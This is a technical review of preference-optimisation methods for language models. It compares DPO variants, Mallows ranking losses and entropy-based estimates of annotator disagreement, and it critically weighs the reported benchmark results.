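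Limiting the gap does not limit how far the policy moves. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses, but not the probability of either one, so both can fall together, as they can under DPO. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives a counterexample with three responses, of which the data compare only two. The IPO loss fixes the ratio between those two, so any amount of probability can move to the third, and the KL divergence from the reference policy can be unbounded. Incomplete coverage also affects the Mallows losses, because they too depend only on differences between the responses in the data. The KL penalty of βc(x) in Chen and colleagues' proposition is therefore a property of the ideal objective and does not guarantee that a trained policy stays near its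 starting point.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) address this problem without a dispersion parameter in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and combine them with a worst-case rule that favours whatever the policies agree on. For a simplified setting, they prove a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover a single policy, whereas guarantees for DPO require coverage of all policies. Agreement between the policies reflects how well the data determine an answer, not whether annotators share an opinion.

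### Other reasons to vary β

Since c(x) gives each prompt its own β, it can be compared with methods that vary β for other reasons. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) first experimented with Anthropic HH, a dataset of about 170,000 dialogues, each with a preferred and a rejected response. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the win rate of a small model, Pythia-1.4B, from 42% to 33%. When they replaced the rejected responses with weaker ones from another model, a higher β tended to help. They concluded that β should be low for closely matched responses and high for pairs that are easy to tell apart.

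Their formula sets the value for a pair at

βᵢ = β₀ × (1 + α × (Mᵢ − M₀))

where β₀ is the usual β, Mᵢ is the current margin β₀Δ for the pair, M₀ is a running average of the margins, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The published method uses the average margin of a whole batch in place of Mᵢ. It also leaves out a fifth of the pairs in each batch, mostly those with unusual margins. On Anthropic HH, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the largest model, Pythia-2.8B, to the dataset's preferred responses in 57.1% of cases, compared with 51.5% after ordinary DPO. Filtering alone gave 53.4%, so the changing β was not responsible for the whole gain.

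Setting β separately for each pair made the results worse. In a mixture with 40% easy pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for DPO, 34.9% with a β for each batch and 16.8% with a β for each pair. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to outliers that receive extreme values of β. As written, the formula also allows a negative β, which would reverse the label. This result is not direct evidence against the Spearman loss, because c(x) is always positive and does not depend on the margin during training.

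In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) set β for each pair with a method called ε-DPO. They check whether a slightly different β would have produced a policy that separates the two responses more clearly. Training new policies for this would take far too much compute, so they estimate them by moving the current policy's token scores slightly towards or away from the reference policy's. If the separation grows steadily with β, the pair gets the higher value, β/(1 − ε), where ε is a small constant. If it shrinks steadily, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). Otherwise β stays the same. The batch average of these values becomes the starting β for the next step.

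Lee and colleagues found that the pairs given a higher β had smaller margins on average than those given a lower one, which is the opposite of β-DPO. Wu and colleagues say a high β makes updates more cautious, while Lee and colleagues say it makes the gradient larger. Both can be right because β, like c(x), has two effects. A small increase in β strengthens the update on a pair when βΔ is below about 1.28 and weakens it above that point. The closely matched pairs, which ε-DPO tends to give a higher β, are more likely to be below it.

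Lee and colleagues compare the methods on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate was 40.3% with DPO, 43.4% with β-DPO and 46.4% with ε-DPO. The first two figures come from other teams' reports, so differences in the training runs could explain part of the gap. ε-DPO raised the win rate from 32.6% to 36.7% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, but scored the same as DPO on a third benchmark, MT-Bench.

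Like β-DPO, the Spearman loss raises β where preferences seem clear, but it uses the prompt's estimated dispersion instead of the margin to measure clarity. Yet ε-DPO raises β where preferences seem unclear and also improves on DPO. A higher benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a method has matched β to human agreement. Chen and colleagues list how dispersion improves performance as an open question. One direct test would be to shuffle the values of c(x) among the prompts and train again. If the gain remained, it would have to come from varying β at all, not from identifying which prompts divide people.

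## How is dispersion estimated, and does the estimate track human disagreement?

No preference dataset comes with values of φ. Chen and colleagues estimate the dispersion factor c(x) from the language model's uncertainty about the next token, and Tang and Feng adopt the method. Chen and colleagues expect the model's next-token probabilities to concentrate on one token when φ is near 0 and people agree, and to be even across the vocabulary when φ = 1 and rankings are random. They use the entropy of these probabilities to estimate dispersion between the two extremes.

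### The entropy proxy

The entropy of a prediction is −Σ p log p, summed over every token in the vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, and log V when all V tokens are. The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the reference policy over the preferred response and record the entropy of its prediction at each position. Do the same for the rejected response.
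2. Add up the entropies along each response and average the two totals.
3. Divide by N log V, the highest entropy possible for a text of N tokens, where N is the length of the longer response.
4. Take the logarithm and reverse its sign, so that confident predictions give a large number.
5. Multiply by a constant a, the same for every prompt, which makes the average over the dataset equal to 1.

If H_w and H_l are the two totals, the result is

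c(x) ≈ −a × log((H_w + H_l) / (2N log V))

An average of 1 matches ordinary DPO, where c(x) = 1 for every prompt. Suppose a dataset contains just two of the prompts that Chen and colleagues quote, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (log V ≈ 10.8), and all responses are equally long. The entropies below are invented.

| Prompt | Entropy per token | Share of maximum | Minus log | c(x), with a ≈ 0.44 | Implied φ |
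|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Kentucky? | 0.6 | 0.055 | 2.89 | 1.26 | 0.53 |
| How do you get over a fear? | 2.0 | 0.185 | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The logarithm compresses differences in entropy. The second prompt has more than three times the entropy of the first, but its c(x) is only 42% lower.

For lists of responses, Tang and Feng average the entropy totals across the list and take N from the longest response. They leave out the constant a, which would only rescale the whole loss in their method.

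### Evidence for the proxy

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on artificial rankings drawn from the Kendall version with a known φ. They took the top item of each ranking as the preferred response and the bottom item as the rejected one, computed the entropy of these choices, and found that the formula matched the true dispersion. A calculation for ten items broadly supports this. At φ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the formula gives 1.85, 0.51 and 0.02 before scaling, while −log φ is 2.30, 0.69 and 0.11. The formula's values are in the right order, and multiplying them by a single constant brings the first two close to −log φ but leaves the third much too low.

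However, this test uses the entropy of the choices themselves, whereas in training the method uses the entropy of a language model's next-token predictions. The simulation contains no language model, so it supports the link between φ and the variety of people's choices, but not the link between those choices and next-token entropy.

On real data, the dispersion estimates for IMDB film reviews range from 0.8 to 1.2, while those for Anthropic HH are skewed and more spread out. The estimates are scaled to average 1 in both datasets, so a narrow range means only that the model's uncertainty is similar from one prompt to the next. It does not establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that preferences about the film reviews are not very diverse, because the estimates could look the same if annotators disagreed about every review to the same extent.

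The sample prompts from Anthropic HH give mixed evidence that the proxy tracks human disagreement. As one would expect, estimated dispersion is low for questions about which city the Summer Palace is in and whether the Battle of Waterloo took place in Belgium, and high for questions about how to become a world-famous writer and why Western society idolises youth. But it is also high for a request for three bullet points on teaching a child to set the dinner table, and for a question about why cartoon characters have four fingers. It isn't obvious that people would disagree much about either.

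### Uncertainty about words

A model can be uncertain about wording when it is certain about content. Suppose it begins its answer about Kentucky's capital with "Frankfort", "The", "It" or "Kentucky", each with probability 1/4. The entropy of the first token is then 1.39, although every version names the same city. The instructions for setting a table probably score as dispersed because there are many good ways to word them.

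Annotators can also split evenly on a prompt with low entropy. One prompt with low estimated dispersion ends with the user thanking the assistant for some information. The reply is easy to predict, so two replies may be nearly identical, leaving annotators little basis for choosing between them.

The more serious case is when people disagree about a question but models are confident. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 language models each write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts for *Artificial Hivemind*. They measured how similar the responses were using embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, while responses to randomly paired prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river, and a smaller group of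 answers called it a weaver. Yet when 25 people compared pairs of responses to such prompts, they often disagreed about which was better.

Answers with similar meanings can still have high token entropy, because a model can express one idea in many ways. But the result shows that a narrow range of answers isn't evidence that people share the same preferences. Earlier preference training may contribute to the narrowness, and both Mallows teams fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained this way.

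A large difference in length also lowers the measured entropy if missing positions count as zero, because the formula divides by the length of the longer response and the shorter one has fewer tokens to contribute. For responses of 450 and 70 tokens with an entropy of 1.5 at every position, the average falls from 1.5 to 0.87. With the constants from the example above, c(x) then rises from 0.86 to 1.10, which moves the pair from below-average to above-average agreement only because one response is much longer. Length was the most common reason for disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' hand-checked samples, so this error would often raise the estimated agreement for pairs on which people disagree.

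In the Mallows model, the dispersion φ(x) depends only on the prompt, but the estimate can also vary with the pair of responses and the reference policy. The estimate would not change with a different group of annotators, because the calculation doesn't use their judgments.

### Datasets with several annotators per pair

Testing the proxy requires pairs that several people have judged. Most preference data are unsuitable, as are the labels in the two teams' Llama experiments, which come from a single reward model. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few preference datasets keep each annotator's labels. It could not use the standard release of HelpSteer2, which contains only averaged ratings, but Zhang and colleagues had already released the individual ratings separately.

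| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | about 10,000 | 4 (two crowdworkers, two experts) |
| HelpSteer2, individual ratings | about 12,000 | 3 to 5 |
| Reddit TL;DR | about 3,200 | 7.6 on average |
| Infinity-Chat, the dataset of Jiang and colleagues | 500 | 25 |

The Reddit figures come from *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which uses such datasets to train on vote shares.

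Four labels give little information about how much people disagree on any single pair. If 60% of people prefer one response, four random annotators will be unanimous 16% of the time. If 90% prefer it, at least one of the four will dissent 34% of the time. The standard error of a 60% share is 24 percentage points with four annotators and 10 with 25. Researchers can still use such data to test whether an estimate tracks disagreement across thousands of pairs.

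### Does model uncertainty predict disagreement?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify contested pairs. For models that give each response a single score, they treated a small difference between two scores as a prediction of disagreement. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that predicted disagreement is higher for a randomly chosen contested pair than for a randomly chosen uncontested one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

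| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | not tested |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | not tested |

All four did slightly worse than guessing. Training on every label instead of the majority vote didn't help, and neither did size. An AI judge had the same weakness on MultiPref, where it named a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. On HelpSteer2 it named a winner somewhat less often in contested pairs (57.3%) than in pairs on which people agreed (64.6%).

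Jiang and colleagues tested next-token probabilities more directly, using 56 language models to score responses by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. They also collected scores from six reward models and four AI judges. The scores correlated less well with average human ratings on the responses that divided annotators most. Part of this drop may be statistical, since contested responses tend to have middling averages, and a narrow range of averages weakens any correlation. They also tested whether the scores matched the average rating, not whether they predicted the spread.

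Other work suggests that whether the estimate tracks human disagreement depends on how one measures uncertainty. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) compared 11 indicators across 29 models and found that human and model-based assessments of difficulty do not always align. Measures of data complexity were closer to annotator disagreement than were uncertainty estimates from conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels instead of one.

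The most encouraging evidence comes from text classification. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 language models label texts that people had also labelled. The models disagreed with one another substantially more on texts where the people disagreed. Across 64 wordings of the instructions, most models' own labels also varied more on those texts. But this variation is entropy over a few labels, so the model's choice of words doesn't affect it. For preference data, a comparable proxy would be how often a model's verdict changes when it is asked in many different ways which response is better.

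Neither Mallows team reports comparing the entropy proxy with repeated human labels, and Chen and colleagues list a more accurate approximation of dispersion as future work. The comparison would take little work, because MultiPref already contains the responses and labels, and computing the entropies takes one pass of the reference policy over each response. The result could be added to the table above, preferably with a control for length.

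*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) distinguishes whether a model's uncertainty correlates with the variance of annotators' answers from whether it matches that variance in size. If a share p of annotators chooses one label, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for a 60 to 40 split and 0.09 for a 90 to 10 split. A model's uncertainty can correlate with this variance and still be far too low throughout. The entropy proxy could meet only the weaker standard, correlation, because its last step discards the overall level of uncertainty.

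### Reward models that predict a distribution

One can train a model to predict disagreement directly instead of inferring it from a model trained for another purpose. Zhang and colleagues built reward models that give each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and treat an annotator's opinion of the response as a draw from it. When two responses are compared, the difference between their draws determines the label. A difference within 0.5 of zero is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 in size is a slight preference, and anything larger is a strong one. Training fits the predicted shares of these labels to the annotators' labels.

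The example below has an average difference of 0.5 in favour of response A in both rows.

| Standard deviation of the difference | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 48% | 48% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |

In the upper row people more or less agree that the responses are close, while in the lower row they hold strong and opposite views. Graded labels distinguish these cases because the cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 fix the unit of measurement. If annotators reported only a winner, an average difference of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 would look the same as an average difference of 2 with a standard deviation of 2, because both imply that 84% prefer A.

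Weighing the two standard deviations against the difference between the means gives each pair a disagreement score, which had an AUROC of 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. An older version, which learns only from which response won and treats the two rewards as independent, reached 0.549 and 0.573 and was much worse at predicting the winner. A third design predicts the share of annotators who would give each score from 1 to 5, and treats a response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. It had the highest AUROC on HelpSteer2, at 0.648.

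These models do only slightly better than guessing. Even at 0.648, an uncontested pair outranks a contested one 35% of the time. They may be more useful for finding extreme cases. Zhang and colleagues used the third design to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and checked by hand the 50 it ranked most divisive. In 21 of them the responses differed in whether they complied or refused, and in eight the prompt was ambiguous.

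A normal distribution has a single peak, so it fits poorly when people split into two groups. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) lets the predicted distribution take other shapes. On both HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, its predicted distributions had several peaks more often when people disagreed more strongly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) also predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and takes its training targets from several annotations of each comparison. All of these methods need repeated labels for training, but not for new prompts. *RE-PO* (2025) instead uses the repeated labels in MultiPref to estimate the reliability of each of the 227 annotators, so it attributes disagreement to people rather than prompts.

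### Estimating φ from labels

With enough rankings of the same responses, φ can be estimated by maximum likelihood. Suppose 21 people rank three responses. Eight give the central ranking, eight reverse one pair, four reverse two and one reverses all three, which makes 19 reversals in total, or 0.905 per person. In the Kendall version of the Mallows model, the maximum likelihood estimate is the φ at which the expected number of reversals per person equals this average. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (2025) proves that only one such value exists, and here it is exactly 0.5.

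The dispersion estimate depends on the normaliser Z, as the log-likelihood in *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) shows. The loss per person is the average distance times −log φ, plus log Z. The two terms for the 21 people are as follows.

| φ | Distance term | log Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 1.59 |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | 1.40 | 1.66 |
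| 1 | 0 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The distance term alone is always smallest at φ = 1. Only log Z, which grows with φ, pulls the estimate back to 0.5.

Typical preference data has too few labels per prompt for this direct approach to work. With four votes on one pair, the Kendall version can only give an estimate of φ = 0 for a unanimous vote, 1/3 for three to one, or 1 for a tie. A network that predicts φ(x) from the prompt could pool information across prompts, and it might be possible to train it together with the policy.

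Tang and Feng's loss cannot be used to learn φ(x), because it leaves out the normaliser. The omission is harmless while φ(x) is fixed in advance, but a network that learned φ(x) from the remaining term would set it to 1 for every prompt, and the policy would learn nothing. Restoring the normaliser is necessary but not quite sufficient, because the normaliser for a smoothed count of violations changes with the gap.

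The Spearman loss is normalised, since its two probabilities, σ(z) and σ(−z), add up to 1, but c(x) and the log-ratio gap appear in it only as a product. For a single label, a larger c(x) lowers the loss when the policy orders the pair as the label does, and a smaller c(x) lowers it when the policy reverses that order. A freely learned c(x) would therefore measure how well the current policy fits the label rather than how far people agree.

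Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, work out when such a scale can be recovered. They use labels that give the strength of each preference, convert that strength into a margin m, and pass (βΔ − m)/q(x) to the sigmoid, where 1/q(x) has the same role as c(x). If the values of this expression are known for A over B, B over C and A over C, each with a margin of 1, they determine the scale. Adding the first two values and subtracting the third cancels the reward differences and leaves −1/q(x). If the margin for A over C were 2, the margins would cancel too, and q(x) could not be recovered. Most prompts in their data have only one pair, which is never enough to determine q(x).

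They therefore fit one small network to all the prompts. They first train five preliminary policies, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and use each policy to compute log-ratio gaps for the remaining fifth. The network learns q(x), within limits of 0.5 and 2, from how far those gaps exceed or fall short of the margins. They then train the final policy with q(x) fixed. They also prove that two prompts with the same margins and the same gaps per token can receive different scales because response lengths vary more for one of them. Dividing each log-ratio by the response's length removes this effect.

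On 800 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a reward model rated the resulting policy above one trained with DPO in 65.3% of cases. With q(x) set to 1 for every prompt and everything else unchanged, the figure was 56.6%. This suggests that a scale for each prompt can help, though each method was trained only once. Khorasani and colleagues do not claim that their scale measures human disagreement. It may reflect uncertain annotators, hard tasks, unclear prompts, or errors in the preliminary policies that have no clear interpretation.

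## Do these losses train better models than pairwise ones?

On most published benchmarks, models trained with a Mallows loss score higher than those trained with DPO. Letting the dispersion factor vary between prompts adds about one percentage point. Tang and Feng's loss has a much larger lead in raw win rate, but that lead shrinks to under a point on one model and reverses on another when the benchmark corrects for answer length.

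### The dispersion factor on its own

The Spearman loss becomes DPO when every prompt has a dispersion factor of 1, so comparing the two isolates the effect of letting the factor vary. Chen and colleagues made this comparison with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, the reward model ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. GPT-4 judged the trained models on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. The learning rate sets the size of each training step.

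| β | Learning rate | DPO | Spearman loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | 37.14% | 37.37% | +0.23 |
| 0.05 | 10⁻⁶ | 40.08% | 41.08% | +1.00 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 27.42% | 29.65% | +2.23 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 36.09% | 37.66% | +1.57 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.56% | 39.75% | −0.81 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 42.55% | 43.10% | +0.55 |

The Spearman loss scored higher in five of the six settings and led by an average of 0.8 points across all six. If the two methods were equally good and the settings independent, the Spearman loss would win at least five of six about 11% of the time. The largest gain came in the setting where both methods did worst. Changing β and the learning rate moved DPO's score by 15 points, so they mattered far more than the dispersion factor.

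In the last row, where both methods did best, each score has a standard deviation of just under 0.8, which is more than the difference between the two scores. Chen and colleagues repeated this comparison with ten random seeds. The Spearman loss had a higher average, a higher best score and a smaller variance, so the result does not depend on one lucky run. They also added the factor to IPO, which rose from 43.38% to 44.73%, and to SimPO, which rose from 50.04% to 51.89%. The standard deviations were again close to 0.8. If the two SimPO scores are treated as independent, the gain is about 1.7 times its standard error.

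*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) tested the dispersion factor again on the same model. This is only a partial replication, because three of the researchers also worked on the original paper. They broke more than ten variants of DPO into components, tested the components separately and combined the useful ones into a new method. Besides the dispersion factor, the new method divides each log-ratio by the length of the response and uses a modified reference policy. The table shows how many points the dispersion factor added to three methods' scores, according to two AI judges.

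| Method before adding the factor | GPT-4, length-controlled | GPT-4, raw | Llama-3-70B, length-controlled | Llama-3-70B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.74 | −0.85 | +2.28 | −0.06 |
| DPO with length normalisation | +1.65 | −0.01 | +0.51 | −0.74 |
| RainbowPO without the factor | +3.14 | +2.04 | +0.57 | −0.26 |

The 3.14-point gain in length-controlled win rate is the largest that either team reports for the factor, and it is nearly three times its standard error. However, Zhao and colleagues chose components by their AlpacaEval scores and searched for better settings as they added each one, so the final gain they report on the same benchmark is probably inflated. Under the second judge, the same change produced a gain of only 0.57 points. Neither judge is clearly more reliable, since GPT-4's verdicts match human ones 68.5% of the time and Llama-3-70B's 67.5%.

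Five of the six length-controlled changes are positive, while five of the six raw changes are negative. This may be because the factor makes answers slightly shorter without making them win more often. In the last row, it reduced the average length by about 2%.

### Results on human preference data

Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, on Anthropic HH, whose preference labels come from people. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a DPO model trained at the same β. It judged every pair in both orders, to cancel any bias towards the first or second position, and a tie counted as half a win. The test prompts came from Anthropic HH, Stack Exchange (mostly programming questions) and Stanford Human Preferences (18 subjects, from cooking to legal advice).

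| Test prompts | Spearman, β = 0.1 | Spearman, β = 0.5 | Kendall, β = 0.1 | Kendall, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | 57.7% | 50.7% | 53.3% | 54.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 54.4% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 53.3% | 56.0% | 54.3% | 56.7% |

All twelve figures favour the Mallows losses, but they are not fully independent because they come from only four Mallows models and two DPO models. The exact percentages correspond to about 150 or 300 prompts per test, which implies a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The 61.1% figure is therefore clearly above 50%, but most of the others, taken individually, are not.

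Comparing the Kendall loss with DPO at the same β is unfair. The Kendall loss has a flatter curve when the gap is large, so the policy must move further to express a strong preference, much as it would under a smaller β. Wu and colleagues found that a β of 0.5 was too high for a similar model on this dataset, and the Kendall loss's lead is larger at 0.5 on all three sets of prompts. Part of that lead may therefore come from an effectively smaller β. This problem affects the Spearman loss less because its factor averages 1.

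Over five runs at β = 0.1, the Spearman model's answers beat DPO's on Anthropic HH about 70% of the time when judged by ArmoRM, compared with 57.7% when judged by GPT-4. Reward models almost never produce exact ties, so a slight but consistent difference in scores can lead to a large win rate.

### Five options and 16 comparisons

Chen and colleagues tested the shape of the Kendall curve in a small simulation where a policy chooses among five options. The simulation has no prompts, so dispersion cannot vary, and they fixed φ at 0.05. Each option gives a random reward, and the option with the higher reward in a comparison wins it. The table shows the averages and the 16 results.

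| Option | Possible rewards | Average reward | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 or 11, equally likely | 15.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 or 3, equally likely | 16.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 18 or 15, equally likely | 16.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 15, rarely 10 | 14.95 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, rarely 4 | 1.03 | 0 | 9 |

Fitting Bradley-Terry to these results ranks option 1 first, 0.91 ahead of options 2 and 3. At β = 0.1, that difference requires a log-ratio gap of 9.1. Starting from equal probabilities, the best policy under DPO would therefore choose option 1 more than 99.9% of the time and average 15.5. Choosing evenly among the first four options would average 15.9.

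Chen and colleagues found that DPO concentrated probability on the apparent winner at small β, while the Kendall loss kept some on the other good options. At the same KL divergence from the reference policy, the Kendall loss gave a higher reward than DPO, and its best result over all values of β was also higher.

The jump in the Kendall curve probably explains this. The 16 comparisons imply that option 1 beats option 2 about 71% of the time. At φ = 0.05, the Kendall formula gives 72% as soon as the gap is above zero, so it can represent this preference while keeping the two options almost equally probable. Keeping them close helped here because the option that looked best in the sample was not the best. If the sample had put option 2 or 3 clearly first, putting most of the probability on that option would have scored higher. One set of 16 results therefore cannot establish that the Kendall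 loss is better in general.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone and measured success with a sentiment classifier. The Spearman loss and DPO performed about equally, as expected, since dispersion factors varied little across these reviews. The Kendall loss reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence. In both experiments, its advantage seems to come from the curve, not from differences in dispersion between prompts.

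### Longer answers and a change of judge

Tang and Feng report much larger gains. They had each model write five responses to each of the roughly 64,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, and ranked the responses with a reward model from the Skywork series. The pairwise methods used the best and worst responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and GPT-5-mini also judged Arena-Hard. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "Top two" means that the loss used the two best responses in order and left the other three unranked.

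| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| SimPO | 44.2% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| Mallows, pair | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Plackett-Luce, single best | 41.3% | 48.1% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| Mallows, single best | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
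| Plackett-Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

The Mallows top-two loss beats DPO by 12.8 points in raw win rate, with a standard error of 1.7 on each score. After length control, the difference is 0.7 points (41.95% against 41.24%). The Mallows pair loss goes from 8.5 points ahead of DPO to 1.9 points behind. Drops this large suggest that the Mallows models won many comparisons by writing longer answers.

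AI judges are known to favour longer responses. Zhao and colleagues cite an evaluation of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a response. Longer answers can also be more helpful, so removing the whole effect of length may unfairly penalise a model that gives useful detail. But you can't tell from a raw win rate whether the extra length is useful detail or padding.

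The results also depend on the judge. On Arena-Hard, the Mallows top-two model leads DPO by 4.6 points with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the Mallows top-two model scores 25.8% and DPO scores 25.9%. The Mallows pair loss still leads DPO by 1.5 points with GPT-5-mini, but the intervals overlap. Tang and Feng's Arena-Hard scores are not corrected for length, so the results may differ because one judge favours long answers more than the other.

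In a further test, GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained models' answers to 1,961 held-out UltraFeedback prompts with the preferred responses in the dataset. The Mallows top-two model won 68.9% of these comparisons and the DPO model won 62.4%, with standard errors of about 1 point. These are also raw win rates, and they come from the same judge that favours the Mallows losses on Arena-Hard.

The results on two other models are mixed. On Gemma-2-9B-it, the Mallows top-two loss beats DPO in raw AlpacaEval win rate (59.8% against 56.1%) but trails it after length control (55.6% against 58.0%). It scores slightly higher than DPO on Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini as the judge (51.0% against 49.4%), though the intervals again overlap. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the loss has a real advantage on AlpacaEval after length control, at 29.6% compared with 23.3% for DPO and 26.3% for SimPO. But its Arena-Hard score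 of 16.9% is almost the same as DPO's 16.8% and below SimPO's 19.3%.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of φ, because Tang and Feng's loss differs from DPO in its shape as well as in the weight it gives each prompt. In their ablations, they vary β, the amount of data, the number of responses and the length of the ranking, one at a time, but they do not hold φ constant or shuffle it between prompts. A baseline with constant φ would be easy to run, because their pair loss would then be the sigmoid loss that Nishimori and colleagues studied. If that baseline scored as well as their full method, estimating dispersion would be unnecessary.

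### The value of longer rankings

The Mallows loss achieves most of its raw gain over DPO with pairs alone. Using the same two responses per prompt, it scores 48.7%, compared with 40.2% for DPO. Tang and Feng then varied the number of responses and how many of them the loss treats as ranked.

| Responses per prompt | Ranked | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini |
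|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | best | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% |
| 3 | best | 40.3% | 50.5% | 36.3% |
| 3 | top two (all) | 39.6% | 49.7% | 36.9% |
| 5 | best | 39.2% | 51.2% | 36.3% |
| 5 | top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% |
| 5 | top three | 41.1% | 52.6% | 37.7% |
| 5 | top four (all) | 39.9% | 51.1% | 37.4% |

The top-two loss with five responses has the best AlpacaEval scores. Tang and Feng suggest this is because the order of weaker responses is harder to judge and adds noise. This is plausible, but the raw scores for five responses differ by less than 2 points, about one standard error. Ranking all five responses improves on a single pair by 0.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.9 points on Arena-Hard, but training takes 3.5 hours instead of 1.5. Longer lists may be worth the extra training time when prompts are scarce, since the top-two loss matched DPO's scores with about 40%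 of the training data.

Splitting the rankings into pairs gave much worse results. A top-two ranking of five responses implies seven pairs, because the best response beats four others and the second-best beats three. DPO trained on all these pairs scored 33.0% after length control and took 11.5 hours to train. Plackett-Luce trained on the same top-two rankings scored 40.1%, and DPO trained on only the best and worst responses scored 41.2%.

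The drop is more likely due to overfitting than to lost information. Each pass over the data contains seven times as many examples, and OpenAI's reward model also overfitted when trained on shuffled pairs. Lost information is unlikely to have such a large effect, because under Plackett-Luce the pairs and the whole ranking estimate the same scores.

A test by Haldar and colleagues supports this explanation. When they trained models with DPO and Plackett-Luce for the same number of optimisation steps, using whole rankings was still better, but only slightly. They measured how well each trained model reproduced a reward model's ranking of five responses, using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was 0.100 with DPO and 0.113 with Plackett-Luce for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.042 and 0.047 for one with 1.5 billion, and 0.448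 and 0.453 for one with 7 billion.

### Mallows, Plackett-Luce and divergence-based losses

Haldar and colleagues also compared both ranking models with their own divergence-based losses, which they extended from pairs to rankings. The two best versions use total variation and reverse KL, which is the KL divergence with its two distributions swapped.

Haldar and colleagues had five generators of different ability each answer 4,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and used a Skywork reward model to rank the answers. They discarded every prompt with a tie or near-tie between neighbouring ranks, which left 1,675 for training. They started from base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. GPT-4.1-mini compared each trained model's answers to the AlpacaEval questions with the answers the same model gave before training.

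| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 81.2% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| Reverse KL | 70.1% | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| Mallows, Tang and Feng's loss | 58.8% | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |
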